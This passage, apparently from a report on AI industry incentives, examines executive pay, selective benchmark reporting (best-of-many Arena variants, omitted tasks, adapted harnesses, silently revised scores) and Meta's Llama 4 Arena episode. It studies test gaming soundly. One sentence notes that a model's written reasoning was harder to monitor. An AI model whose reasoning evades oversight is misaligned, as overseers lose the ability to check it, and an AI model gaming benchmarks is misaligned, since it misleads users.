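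An AI company designs most of its own safety tests and finds most of its own incidents, so a bonus for having few incidents would give staff a reason to look less hard for them. A board could instead reward things that outsiders confirm, such as finishing the agreed tests before a release or withstanding a test attack by outside security experts.

A company could also take back pay later. Since the mid-2010s, UK regulators have allowed banks to reclaim senior managers' bonuses for seven years or more, because bad loans can take that long to fail. After the scandal over unauthorised accounts, Wells Fargo's directors cancelled or reclaimed about $136 million of two former leaders' pay. Reclaiming pay seems a better fit for AI, where the harm from a careless decision may appear long after the bonus is paid, but Meta's policy allows it only after accounting errors.

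### Why founders' pay is a weak signal

Founders of AI companies own so much stock that their annual pay hardly matters to them. Zuckerberg has pledged 12 million shares as security for loans, and Meta says these are about 3.5% of his holding, so he owns roughly 340 million. At $620 a share, a 1% rise in the price makes him $2.1 billion richer, which is more than any bonus a board could plausibly offer. Courtney Yu of Equilar told Reuters that founders who run companies can live off the shares they already own and typically take little in annual pay.

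For the same reason, whether a founder's pay includes a safety condition is poor evidence of whether he cares about safety. A billionaire who accepts a safety condition on $1 million of pay risks almost nothing relative to his wealth.

Anthropic's founders have tried to weaken the link between the company's value and their own wealth by pledging to give away 80% of their shares. Suppose a founder with $25 billion in shares must decide whether to delay a model, and the delay would reduce the company's value by 10%. The founder would lose $2.5 billion on paper, but only $500 million of the fortune they intend to keep, which should make the delay easier. However, the causes they support would lose $2 billion, and a founder who believes in those causes may find that harder to accept than a smaller fortune. Gerut notes that the pledges aren't legally binding. The founders also keep control of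 the company after giving their shares away.

Money may not drive these executives. A person with several billion dollars gains little from another billion but may care a lot about building the most capable model first, and companies don't have to disclose that motive in their filings.

Formal pay is more informative about hired executives than about founders. Bosworth and Li didn't found Meta, and their options could be worth more than everything the company has paid them so far. Their grants also show that a board can attach a demanding condition to a very large sum. Meta's directors chose to tie about $626 million for each of four people to the share price.

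## How can a company choose which benchmark results the public sees?

Executives whose wealth depends on a share price need investors to believe that their company's models are among the best. Most investors can't test a model properly, so they rely on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. The developer usually runs these tests itself before a launch and decides which results to publish, so it can mislead people even if every number it publishes is accurate.

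### How Arena turns votes into ratings

The best-known ranking comes from outside the companies. On Arena, a public website formerly named Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A simple count of wins would flatter models that had met weak opponents. Arena instead uses a method that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which finds the set of ratings that best explains all the votes. The chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

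P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 20 points above it about 53%.

The gaps between the top companies are small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University, lists March 2026 ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. By the formula, people would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's in about 53 contests out of 100, a difference few users would notice. But the leaderboard still ranks the companies, and executives quote first places. In April 2025, for example, Pichai told Alphabet's investors that Gemini 2.5 Pro had entered the leaderboard at number one by a significant margin. A rank is also easier for journalists to report than a dozen test scores, and it comes from voters who don't work for the company.

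### The best of several tries

Picking the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's quality, as the example under Goodhart's law showed. On Arena, the size of the exaggeration depends on the number of votes. Suppose a company submits several equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest rating, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. On average, the highest of 10 draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 27 is 2.0 above it. The published variant will therefore look about 31 points better than it is if the company submits 10 variants, and about 40 points better if it submits 27.

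For evenly matched models, the error is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, so roughly 300 votes would give an error of 20 points. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes before it reports a rating, which reduces the error to about 11 points.

| Equally good variants tested | False gain if the error is 20 points | False gain if the error is 11 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
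| 2 | 11 | 6 |
| 10 | 31 | 17 |
| 27 | 40 | 22 |
| 50 | 45 | 25 |

Even the smaller error falsely raises the best of 27 scores by 22 points, which was the gap between first and fourth place in March 2026.

In practice the variants aren't equally good, so part of the gain is real. Let q be the standard deviation of the variants' real quality and e that of the error. If k is the multiple for the number of tries (2.0 for 27), then

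real gain = k × q² / √(q² + e²)

false gain = k × e² / √(q² + e²)

If q is 20 and e is 11, the best of 27 variants will score about 46 points above the average variant, and 35 of those points are real. If e is 20, it will score 57 points above the average, but only half of that lead is real. More votes reduce e, so most of the gain from trying many variants becomes real. "Real" here means only that Arena's visitors prefer the variant, possibly for its tone.

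### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) showed that some companies were testing many variants in private. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which sells language models and competes on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of their models to voters less often than those of larger rivals. They gathered records of 2 million contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers.

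Arena's published records left out the private tests, so the team collected contests from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. On a separate leaderboard for models that read images, they found 16 more from Meta. They found none from academic labs. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker, and Meta was bound to stand out just before a launch. Still, Arena did not require companies to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

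To show how this could affect the ranking, the team simulated variants with an average rating of 1,200. In the body of the paper, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, but the paper's summary box gives about 100 points for testing 10. Both numbers depend on how much the team assumed the variants would differ, so neither measures an actual effect on Arena.

They also experimented on the real site by submitting the same small Cohere model twice, without telling Arena. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The 17-point gap between identical models is about what chance would produce. The 38-point gap probably partly reflects a real difference between the versions, since chance alone would seldom produce one so wide. The team showed that a company can move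 up several places by submitting twice, but two pairs are too few to tell how much companies gained in practice.

Private testing also supplies companies with data. Each contest sends a real person's request to the developers of both models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while all 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. The data is valuable because people repeat requests, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

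The team then trained three copies of a small model on data in which Arena contests made up 0%, 30% or 70%. An AI model judged the copies against one of Meta's small models on 500 difficult Arena requests. The copies' win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. So the Arena data made the model better at winning Arena-style contests without making it more knowledgeable, although the experiment doesn't show that any company trained its models this way.

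### Arena's reply and what has changed

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that large companies submit more variants because they develop more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. It pointed out that the simulated gains came from a spread chosen for the simulation, and that the ratings of the identical models had overlapping margins of error. By its own analysis, 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would add only about 11 points, and the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

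The 11 points are plausible. With 3,000 votes the error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 variants gains about 14 points by luck. A variant with only Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes can gain more, and the false gain is largest on launch day, which matters most for publicity because journalists are writing about the ranking. Suppose the best of 27 variants has 1,000 votes and a false gain of 22 points at launch. An extra 1,000 votes after release would halve that gain, and an extra 9,000 would cut it to about 2 points. The critics are therefore right about the rating at launch, even though Arena is right about it in the long run.

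Part of the disagreement comes from counting different models. Arena complained that the paper gave open models 8.8% of the contests when the true figure was 40.9%. The paper's 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the 29.7% for open-weight models brings the total to 38.5%. Arena had a stronger objection to the training experiment, in which an AI judge decided the results instead of human voters. It also argued, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that if private testing helps companies build models that people prefer, "that's a positive thing". That is fair, but private testing can also raise a company's score without improving its model.

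Arena has since made several changes. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of a model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*). It now lists the models it has retired. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a company that shows a model on Arena before release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. During the dispute over Llama 4, Arena had said in a statement, reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a customised version.

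The study's two most important recommendations were to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a company could test, perhaps to three at a time. Arena adopted neither, and its policy still lets companies test multiple variants, sends them the results privately and removes the models afterwards. Readers can't tell whether a company's first-place model was the best of two variants or the best of 40. In July 2026 Arena recalculated one Anthropic model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason in the changelog. Arena could score every model using only votes cast from its release date onwards, which would remove the gain that comes from chance when a company picks its highest-scoring variant, but keep the gain from picking a better one.

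### What goes into a launch announcement

On Arena, the voters and the rules are at least the same for everyone. When a company publishes its own results, it also chooses the tests, the competitors and the conditions. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares six models on 40 tests. OpenAI explained many of its choices in footnotes, so readers can see how they work unusually easily.

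OpenAI included some tests on which its new model, Astra, lost. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Astra also trailed Fable 5.1, 61.2 to 65.7, on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. A company has less reason to hide results like these when outsiders publish them too.

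The choice of competitors is harder to judge. Every competing model in the table came from Anthropic or Google. Google's only entry was Gemini 3.8 Flash, from its cheaper line of models, and it had scores in eight of the 40 rows. In 13 rows, OpenAI compared Astra only with its own previous model or with no model at all. It left Fable 5.1's score blank on Artificial Analysis's index of coding ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fable 5.1 leads that index with 70 to Astra's 67. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 only two days earlier, so OpenAI may not have had the score.

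The blanks are most common in the safety results. Five of the six rows on alignment, or how far the model does what people intend, have no rival's score. In one of them, Astra has 100% and no other model, not even another of OpenAI's, has a score. According to The Next Web, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that the system card, the document in which OpenAI reports its tests and risks, did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. OpenAI did volunteer that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which is better evidence of candour than a column of zeros on tests that nobody else can run.

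The number of attempts per question can change a ranking too. In February 2025 xAI published a chart in which its Grok 3 models beat OpenAI's o3-mini on a mathematics competition. TechCrunch reported that the highest Grok scores counted the most common answer in 64 attempts at each question, and that xAI had left out OpenAI's score under the same rule. o3-mini did better on first attempts. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time and its wrong answers differ from one another, the most common of 64 answers will nearly always be right. OpenAI handled this better when reporting Astra's results on SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code. It reported 88.0% for one attempt and 99.2% within four, gave both scores for the previous model too, and put the lower figure in the table.

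A company can also leave out some of a benchmark's tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had just scored 74.5%. OpenAI had run only 477 of the 500 tasks, and said in a note that these were the ones it had validated on its own infrastructure. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 of the others, its score would have been about 71.5%, below Claude's. GPT-5 would probably have solved some of them, but whether it kept its 0.4-point lead would have depended on how many.

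More computing time usually raises a model's score, and the public can't always buy as much as the company used. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. Fortune (2025) reported the following month that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently told its maker, Epoch AI, not to disclose this until the announcement. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing time, a stronger setup or a different selection of problems.

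For Astra, OpenAI took each score from whichever reasoning effort level gave the highest result, another case of picking the best of several tries. Customers who want the advertised performance may need a different setting for each task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave six models the same reasoning budget on its main set of tests, but it ran Anthropic's models on a setting named "xhigh" and OpenAI's on "high" because each company defines its own levels.

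Companies can also revise scores after launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI had changed several of Astra's figures after publishing them on 3 September. According to The Next Web, she compared archived copies and found five altered metrics. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Not all the changes favoured OpenAI, which said that most tests vary by a few points from run to run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. Reuel and Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Run-to-run variation fits most of these edits, but readers can't check because OpenAI didn't mark what it had changed.

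### The test setup and ARC-AGI-3

The largest difference in the Astra table came from the software around the model, which controls what the model remembers between steps and which tools it can use. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model must work out by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, normally gives every model the same simple setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI prefers a setup that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

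ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figures for the newer model in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). For the older model, GPT-6 Astra, the setup mattered more than the amount of reasoning. It scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than in the standard setup at maximum effort. The adapted runs were also cheaper.

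OpenAI has a reasonable case for its setup. Any developer can use the same features, so the higher score is closer to what customers will get. ARC Prize has a reasonable case too, because it can compare companies fairly only if it treats their models alike. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

OpenAI went wrong in the comparison. Its table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the standard setup. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's own setup. Five weeks earlier, however, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued that the standard setup badly understated Sol's ability, so the company knew that Sol's 7.8% was not comparable. Nvidia later built a setup in which Opus 5 cleared every level, according to The Next Web. On the standard setup, the improvement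 from Sol to Astra was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which was impressive enough to report without the larger one.

### Studies that count what is missing

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single announcement. Industry employees made up 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors, and academics 39.0%. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek conclude that developers use benchmarks mainly to tell a story of progress.

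A company could produce such a table without lying, even if its model were no better than its rival's. Suppose two models are equally good overall, and each wins 15 of 30 benchmarks by a small margin. Each company can then publish a table of the 15 benchmarks its own model wins. But the variety that Baack and colleagues found also has innocent causes. A video model and a coding model need different tests, and developers drop old tests once every model does well on them. The researchers recorded what companies highlighted, so they couldn't see which results companies had obtained but left out.

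*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) comes closer to counting omissions. It checks the main launch tables of four recent Chinese models for seven benchmarks of how well models use information in very long documents. None of the 28 possible results appears. For seven benchmarks of coding and carrying out tasks, the same tables include 20 of 28. Four of the missing long-document results appear elsewhere, but for an earlier stage of a model or a much smaller test version. The study had found that models fail on this kind of task, so its choice of benchmarks wasn't neutral. Some developers may never have run these benchmarks, though that would still be a choice about what to measure.

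Companies also report few results on social bias. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tracks a sample of 56 benchmarks across 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Eight of the releases include MMLU or its harder version, while three include a bias benchmark from the sample, and none of those three used more than two measures of bias.

However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a common scale, found no statistically significant sign that models do better on the benchmarks developers tend to optimise for. It compared models' estimated ability on nine such benchmarks with their ability on ten others, and checked the difference against random splits of the benchmarks. If companies trained for the popular tests or reported them selectively, their models should look better on those nine. With only 19 benchmarks, though, the comparison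 could easily miss a modest effect. The result suggests that the broad picture of which models are strong is roughly right, and that selective reporting matters most when companies are close together.

### Do the remedies work?

Independent testing removes most of a company's choices, but it is expensive. ARC Prize published 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra, covering six levels of effort in each of two setups, and they cost about $360,000. Few outside organisations can spend that much on each new model. Artificial Analysis has added more private test sets to its index, which makes it harder for developers to train on the questions. But private questions don't guarantee independence, as OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath showed.

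A company that discloses its test setup in a footnote is protected from the charge of lying, but most readers will remember only the score. ARC Prize and OpenAI both disclosed that Astra had used a different setup, but The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without saying so. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes the two setups, but its *Results* page, a list of models by date, lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% without naming the setup.

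Chen suggests that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published score, which would take almost no effort. A more ambitious approach would follow medicine, where researchers register a trial and its main outcome before they recruit patients, so that they can't switch to a more flattering outcome later. An AI company could announce which benchmarks, rivals and settings it will report before it tests a new model. This would be harder to enforce than in medicine, because hospitals and patients would notice if a drug trial had already begun, but a company can run a benchmark privately before registering it.

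## What happened with Meta's Llama 4 benchmark scores?

In April 2025 Meta advertised a new Llama 4 model with a benchmark score from a different version that the public could not download. Reporters, researchers and people from Meta have since described how this happened. Their accounts show in more detail than usual how an executive's goal may affect the people who build and test a model.

### The months before the launch

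Llama is Meta's family of open-weight models. Its developers worked in GenAI, a generative AI unit that Meta created in 2023 under the executive Ahmad Al-Dahle in response to ChatGPT, according to *In pursuit of godlike technology, Mark Zuckerberg amps up the AI race*, a New York Times article syndicated in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald.

In January 2025 a Chinese company, DeepSeek, released a model that rivalled the best American ones, apparently at a fraction of the cost. *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Meta had set up four groups of engineers to find out how DeepSeek had done it. One group was to study DeepSeek's training data and another to look for ways to redesign Llama, according to Neowin's *Meta creates four 'war rooms' to unravel how DeepSeek is outperforming rivals*. Meta's director of AI infrastructure had reportedly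 told colleagues that DeepSeek's model might outperform even the next Llama. These details came from anonymous employees. A Meta spokesperson said only that the company regularly evaluated all competing models.

On 29 January, Zuckerberg told investors that the goal with Llama 3 had been to make open models competitive with closed ones, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (call reproduced in Steiner, 2025, *Zuckerberg says he's focused on growing Facebook's 'cultural influence'*). He also said he kept telling his teams that the year would be "intense", because they had about 48 weeks to get on the trajectory he wanted. He didn't say which test Llama 4 should lead on, and the bonus priorities for Meta's top executives that year set no benchmark target either.

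Employees later told CNBC that Zuckerberg had been "agitated" by his rivals' success at the start of the year and had moved resources from Meta's long-term research group to GenAI. In a Bloomberg report, staff described late nights, weekend work and constant check-ins whenever he took a close interest in a project. Wilkins summarises both reports in *Mark Zuckerberg Is Reportedly Absolutely Furious at His Own Failure*.

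On Friday 4 April, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had postponed Llama 4 at least twice and might do so again, citing two people familiar with the matter whose account The Fly summarised. The model had done worse than Meta hoped on technical benchmarks, particularly in reasoning and mathematics. Jaiswal (2025), in *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*, adds that Meta also thought it weaker than OpenAI's models at humanlike voice conversation. According to The Decoder's *Meta reportedly prepares to launch Llama 4 after delays and internal overhaul*, the early results had led Meta to change both the model's architecture and how it managed the project. The Information's sources expected a release later in the month, but Meta released the models on Saturday 5 April, the day after the report.

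### The launch and the 1417

Meta published two models, Scout and the larger Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which was still in training. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the launch announcement, claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks. Near the start, it also claimed the best performance for the cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". This Elo rating put Meta second on LMArena, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

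Meta disclosed in small print that the version of Maverick it put on Arena was "optimized for conversationality", The Verge reported, crediting TechCrunch with the discovery. People who had downloaded Maverick were already noticing that it did not behave like the model on Arena. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, compared the two sets of answers and wrote that "they aren't close", in a post quoted by Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), found the Arena version juvenile and the downloadable one "quite smart", with a reasonable tone. He thought the version Meta had used for publicity was damaging the reputation of a better model.

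On 8 April Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, including the users' requests, the answers and the votes. According to The Decoder (2025), that version consistently wrote longer answers, with more formatting and a lot of emoji. In the statement that Willison reposted, Arena added that Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that it was changing its rules. Arena then had users vote on the public version. By 11 April that version ranked 32nd, below older models such as GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025).

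The public version of Maverick was probably better than its rank of 32nd suggests. The Decoder noted that Arena also ranked an older Chinese model, Qwen 2.5, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which many people were using for serious work, and that score differences were often small. Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 49 points across seven other tests, more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but one fewer than GPT-4o and four fewer than DeepSeek's V3.

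### Did Meta advertise a model that it had not released?

Meta has never denied that the version of Llama 4 Maverick it entered on Arena differed from the one it released. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the Arena entry was a chat-optimised version that Meta had "experimented with" and that "also performs well" on the leaderboard. AiNews gives the full statement, in which Meta presents the entry as part of its ordinary work on model variants. Zuckerberg was blunter in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, published on 29 April. He said it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning.

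Whether Meta was open enough about this remains in dispute. In its favour, both the model's name on Arena and Meta's announcement included the word "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. Arena had to tighten the rules afterwards, which suggests that they had left some room for Meta's reading. But Meta did not tell readers that the downloadable model would probably score lower, and it invited them to download Maverick a line or two below the 1417 score.

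The claim about cost had a similar problem. If the experimental version's answers were twice as long, each would cost about twice as much at the same price per token. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, sensibly treats the 1417 score as a marketing claim, separate from the benchmark results in Meta's technical documentation.

Arena has an option called style control that adjusts its ratings for the length and formatting of answers. The Decoder found that this moved the experimental version from second place to fifth. The public version was about 27 places below that, so length and formatting probably explain only a small part of the gap. Chattiness, flattery and other aspects of tone may explain much of the rest, since style control doesn't measure them.

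### Did it pick the best of many variants?

The evidence is circumstantial. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta variants on Arena in the run-up to the launch. Nobody outside Meta knows how the other variants scored or how many of them were versions of Maverick. Meta could have picked the variant with the highest rating, or it could have planned from the start to submit its most conversational model and used the others for something else.

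Luck alone probably doesn't explain the result, since Zuckerberg himself attributed it to deliberate tuning. A team can also combine tuning with selection by seeing how voters respond to one variant and making the next more like the winner. After a month of this, it may have a model that Arena's visitors really do prefer. The improvement could still be no help to someone who wants a spreadsheet formula or a proof.

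### Did it train on the test questions?

This is the most serious accusation, because it would make the scores of the released model unreliable too, and it has the least support. It comes from an anonymous post on a Chinese forum, translated by Neowin. The writer claimed to have worked on Llama 4 and to have resigned. According to the post, the company's leaders had suggested mixing test sets from various benchmarks into post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers, so that the results would look "okay". The writer also described an end-of-April deadline, after which the leaders might stop investing.

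Al-Dahle replied, "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he denied the claim publicly and under his own name, while the person who made it was unnamed. The unnamed writer had also heard that Meta's vice-president of AI had resigned for the same reason. Meta's head of AI research had left a few days before the launch, but Lambert thought this was probably unrelated to Llama 4.

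Independent testing doesn't easily settle whether Meta prepared its models for well-known tests. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests, which rules out invented scores, but they included public question sets such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. A model that had trained on those questions would do well no matter who ran the test. Unfamiliar tests are more useful. In a Fiction.live test about the plots of long stories, Maverick got 28.1% right at 120,000 tokens and Scout 15.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%. Preparation for well-known tests could explain that gap, but so could the models being bad at long documents. A better check would be to rewrite the questions of a famous benchmark and see whether Llama 4's scores fell more than other models' did.

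Test questions can also end up in a model's training data without anyone intending it. Developers train on text from the public web, which often includes popular benchmarks, as heise online points out. Al-Dahle's denial could therefore be honest even if the training data did include some of the questions.

He said the early reviews were poor because Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and other companies' services needed several days to get them running properly. Some evidence supports this. Scout's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 36 to 43 when the firm began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", which it had been marking wrong. Maverick gained only one point from the change.

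### LeCun's account

In January 2026 a much better-known critic, Yann LeCun, spoke up. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was leaving Meta after more than a decade, most recently as its chief AI scientist. He told Heikkilä, in her Financial Times interview *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

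Many outlets took this as proof. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, for example, said he had confirmed "benchmark manipulation". But he may have been describing only what was already public. Meta had used the experimental version for Arena and, as far as anyone knows, the released one for the other benchmarks, which is using different models for different benchmarks. If he meant that Meta had tuned a separate model for each test, that would be a new and much worse disclosure, but the interview contains no example of one. He also didn't repeat the claim about training on test questions.

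LeCun also had a personal stake in how Meta's language models were judged. He thinks such models are a dead end on the way to superintelligence, he was raising money for a company with a different approach, and Meta had put him under a 28-year-old manager whom he called inexperienced. He had recently said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, so he probably heard about the benchmarks from colleagues. He could still be right, and he surely knew people on the team, but his remark is informed hearsay and should not count as a confession.

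LeCun also said Zuckerberg was "really upset", lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole GenAI organisation. He said many people had left and more would follow.

### The reorganisation

Other reports broadly agree about what happened to GenAI. According to investingLive's (2025) summary, the Wall Street Journal reported in mid-May that Meta had delayed Behemoth, that executives were frustrated with the Llama 4 team, and that 11 of the 14 researchers behind the original Llama had left. In April, Meta had claimed that Behemoth, although still in training, beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and mathematics benchmarks.

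On 27 May, Meta's chief product officer, Chris Cox, told staff in a memo that the company was splitting its generative AI work between a products team and a unit named AGI Foundations, which would build Llama. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that Al-Dahle would lead AGI Foundations with a colleague. Employees told CNBC that they saw this as a sign that Zuckerberg was dissatisfied with Al-Dahle.

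According to The Decoder's *Zuckerberg forms elite AI team to catch up with competitors*, Zuckerberg then began recruiting about 50 people for a "superintelligence" group, interviewed most of the candidates himself and rearranged the office so that the group would sit near him. Meta invested about $15 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) describes the creation of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Wang was leading by the end of June.

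Schein thought that employees learn a great deal from how a leader reacts to a crisis. Depending on why Zuckerberg was upset, Meta's employees could have learned either that the company would not tolerate misleading scores or that it would not tolerate losing. LeCun's words fit both. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly forming an 'AI Superintelligence' team* relays that Bloomberg's sources spoke of frustration with the model's quality and its public reception. In his interview with Patel, three weeks after the launch, Zuckerberg showed no sign of regarding the Arena entry as misconduct and cited it as evidence that such benchmarks are easy to game. On balance, the GenAI staff more likely concluded that they had lost their standing because Llama 4 disappointed, which would do little to make the next team more careful about its charts.

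The pressure for speed seems to have continued under the new management. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that Zuckerberg had urged Wang's team to move faster (*Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*). Meta called this "manufactured tension without basis in fact".

### How Meta talked about benchmarks afterwards

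Zuckerberg told Patel that optimising too much for rankings like Arena had "led us astray", because the models that did well there had not produced the best product or the most use. He said Meta's benchmark was now "user value in Meta AI", its assistant. Patel objected that nobody could compare other companies' models on that. Zuckerberg answered that Meta might be able to, by running other models itself. User value is a reasonable thing for a company to optimise, and perhaps harder for its own researchers to fake than a public leaderboard score. But outsiders can't see the results, so it would be a worse public standard than Arena, where someone did notice the problem with Llama 4's score.

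He was also more modest about the next models than he had been a year earlier, when the goal was to lead. In January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, he told investors that the first ones from the new lab "will be good" and that, more importantly, they would show how fast Meta was improving.

Meta made stronger claims again in October 2026, when it introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. In a post titled *Muse Wonder*, it claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks. The following month Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder a score of 44 on its general index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. These results are compatible because a model can lead on some tasks and trail overall, and because the 44 was not for the Full version. Given what happened with Llama 4, readers would still want to know which of the two models produced each of Meta's scores.

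### From Zuckerberg's goal to the chart

The evidence for some steps in the Llama 4 story is much stronger than for others. People often tell it as a simple case of target pressure, in which the boss demanded first place and the staff faked the result.

| Step | What supports it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg wanted Llama 4 to lead and told his teams the year would be intense | His words to investors | Documented |
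| He put GenAI under heavy pressure after DeepSeek's success | Staff quoted by CNBC, Bloomberg and The Information; LeCun | Anonymous or interested witnesses |
| Llama 4 missed Meta's own hopes on benchmarks | Two people quoted by The Information | Anonymous witnesses |
| Meta tuned a version for conversation and advertised its score | The launch announcement; Zuckerberg to Patel | Documented |
| Meta chose that version because it scored highest | Singh and colleagues' count of private variants | Inferred |
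| The pressure caused the tuning and the choice | The order of events | Inferred |
| Leaders suggested training on test questions | One forum post, which Al-Dahle denied | Anonymous and contested |

No named witness supports the most important link in the story, that pressure led people to fudge the results. Some readers treat LeCun as that witness, and Windows Central, for instance, reports that he blamed the flop on Zuckerberg's push for speed. But in the interview itself, he connects the pressure with a breakdown in communication and a team that chose safe, proven methods over new ideas, and doesn't say it led anyone to fudge the results.

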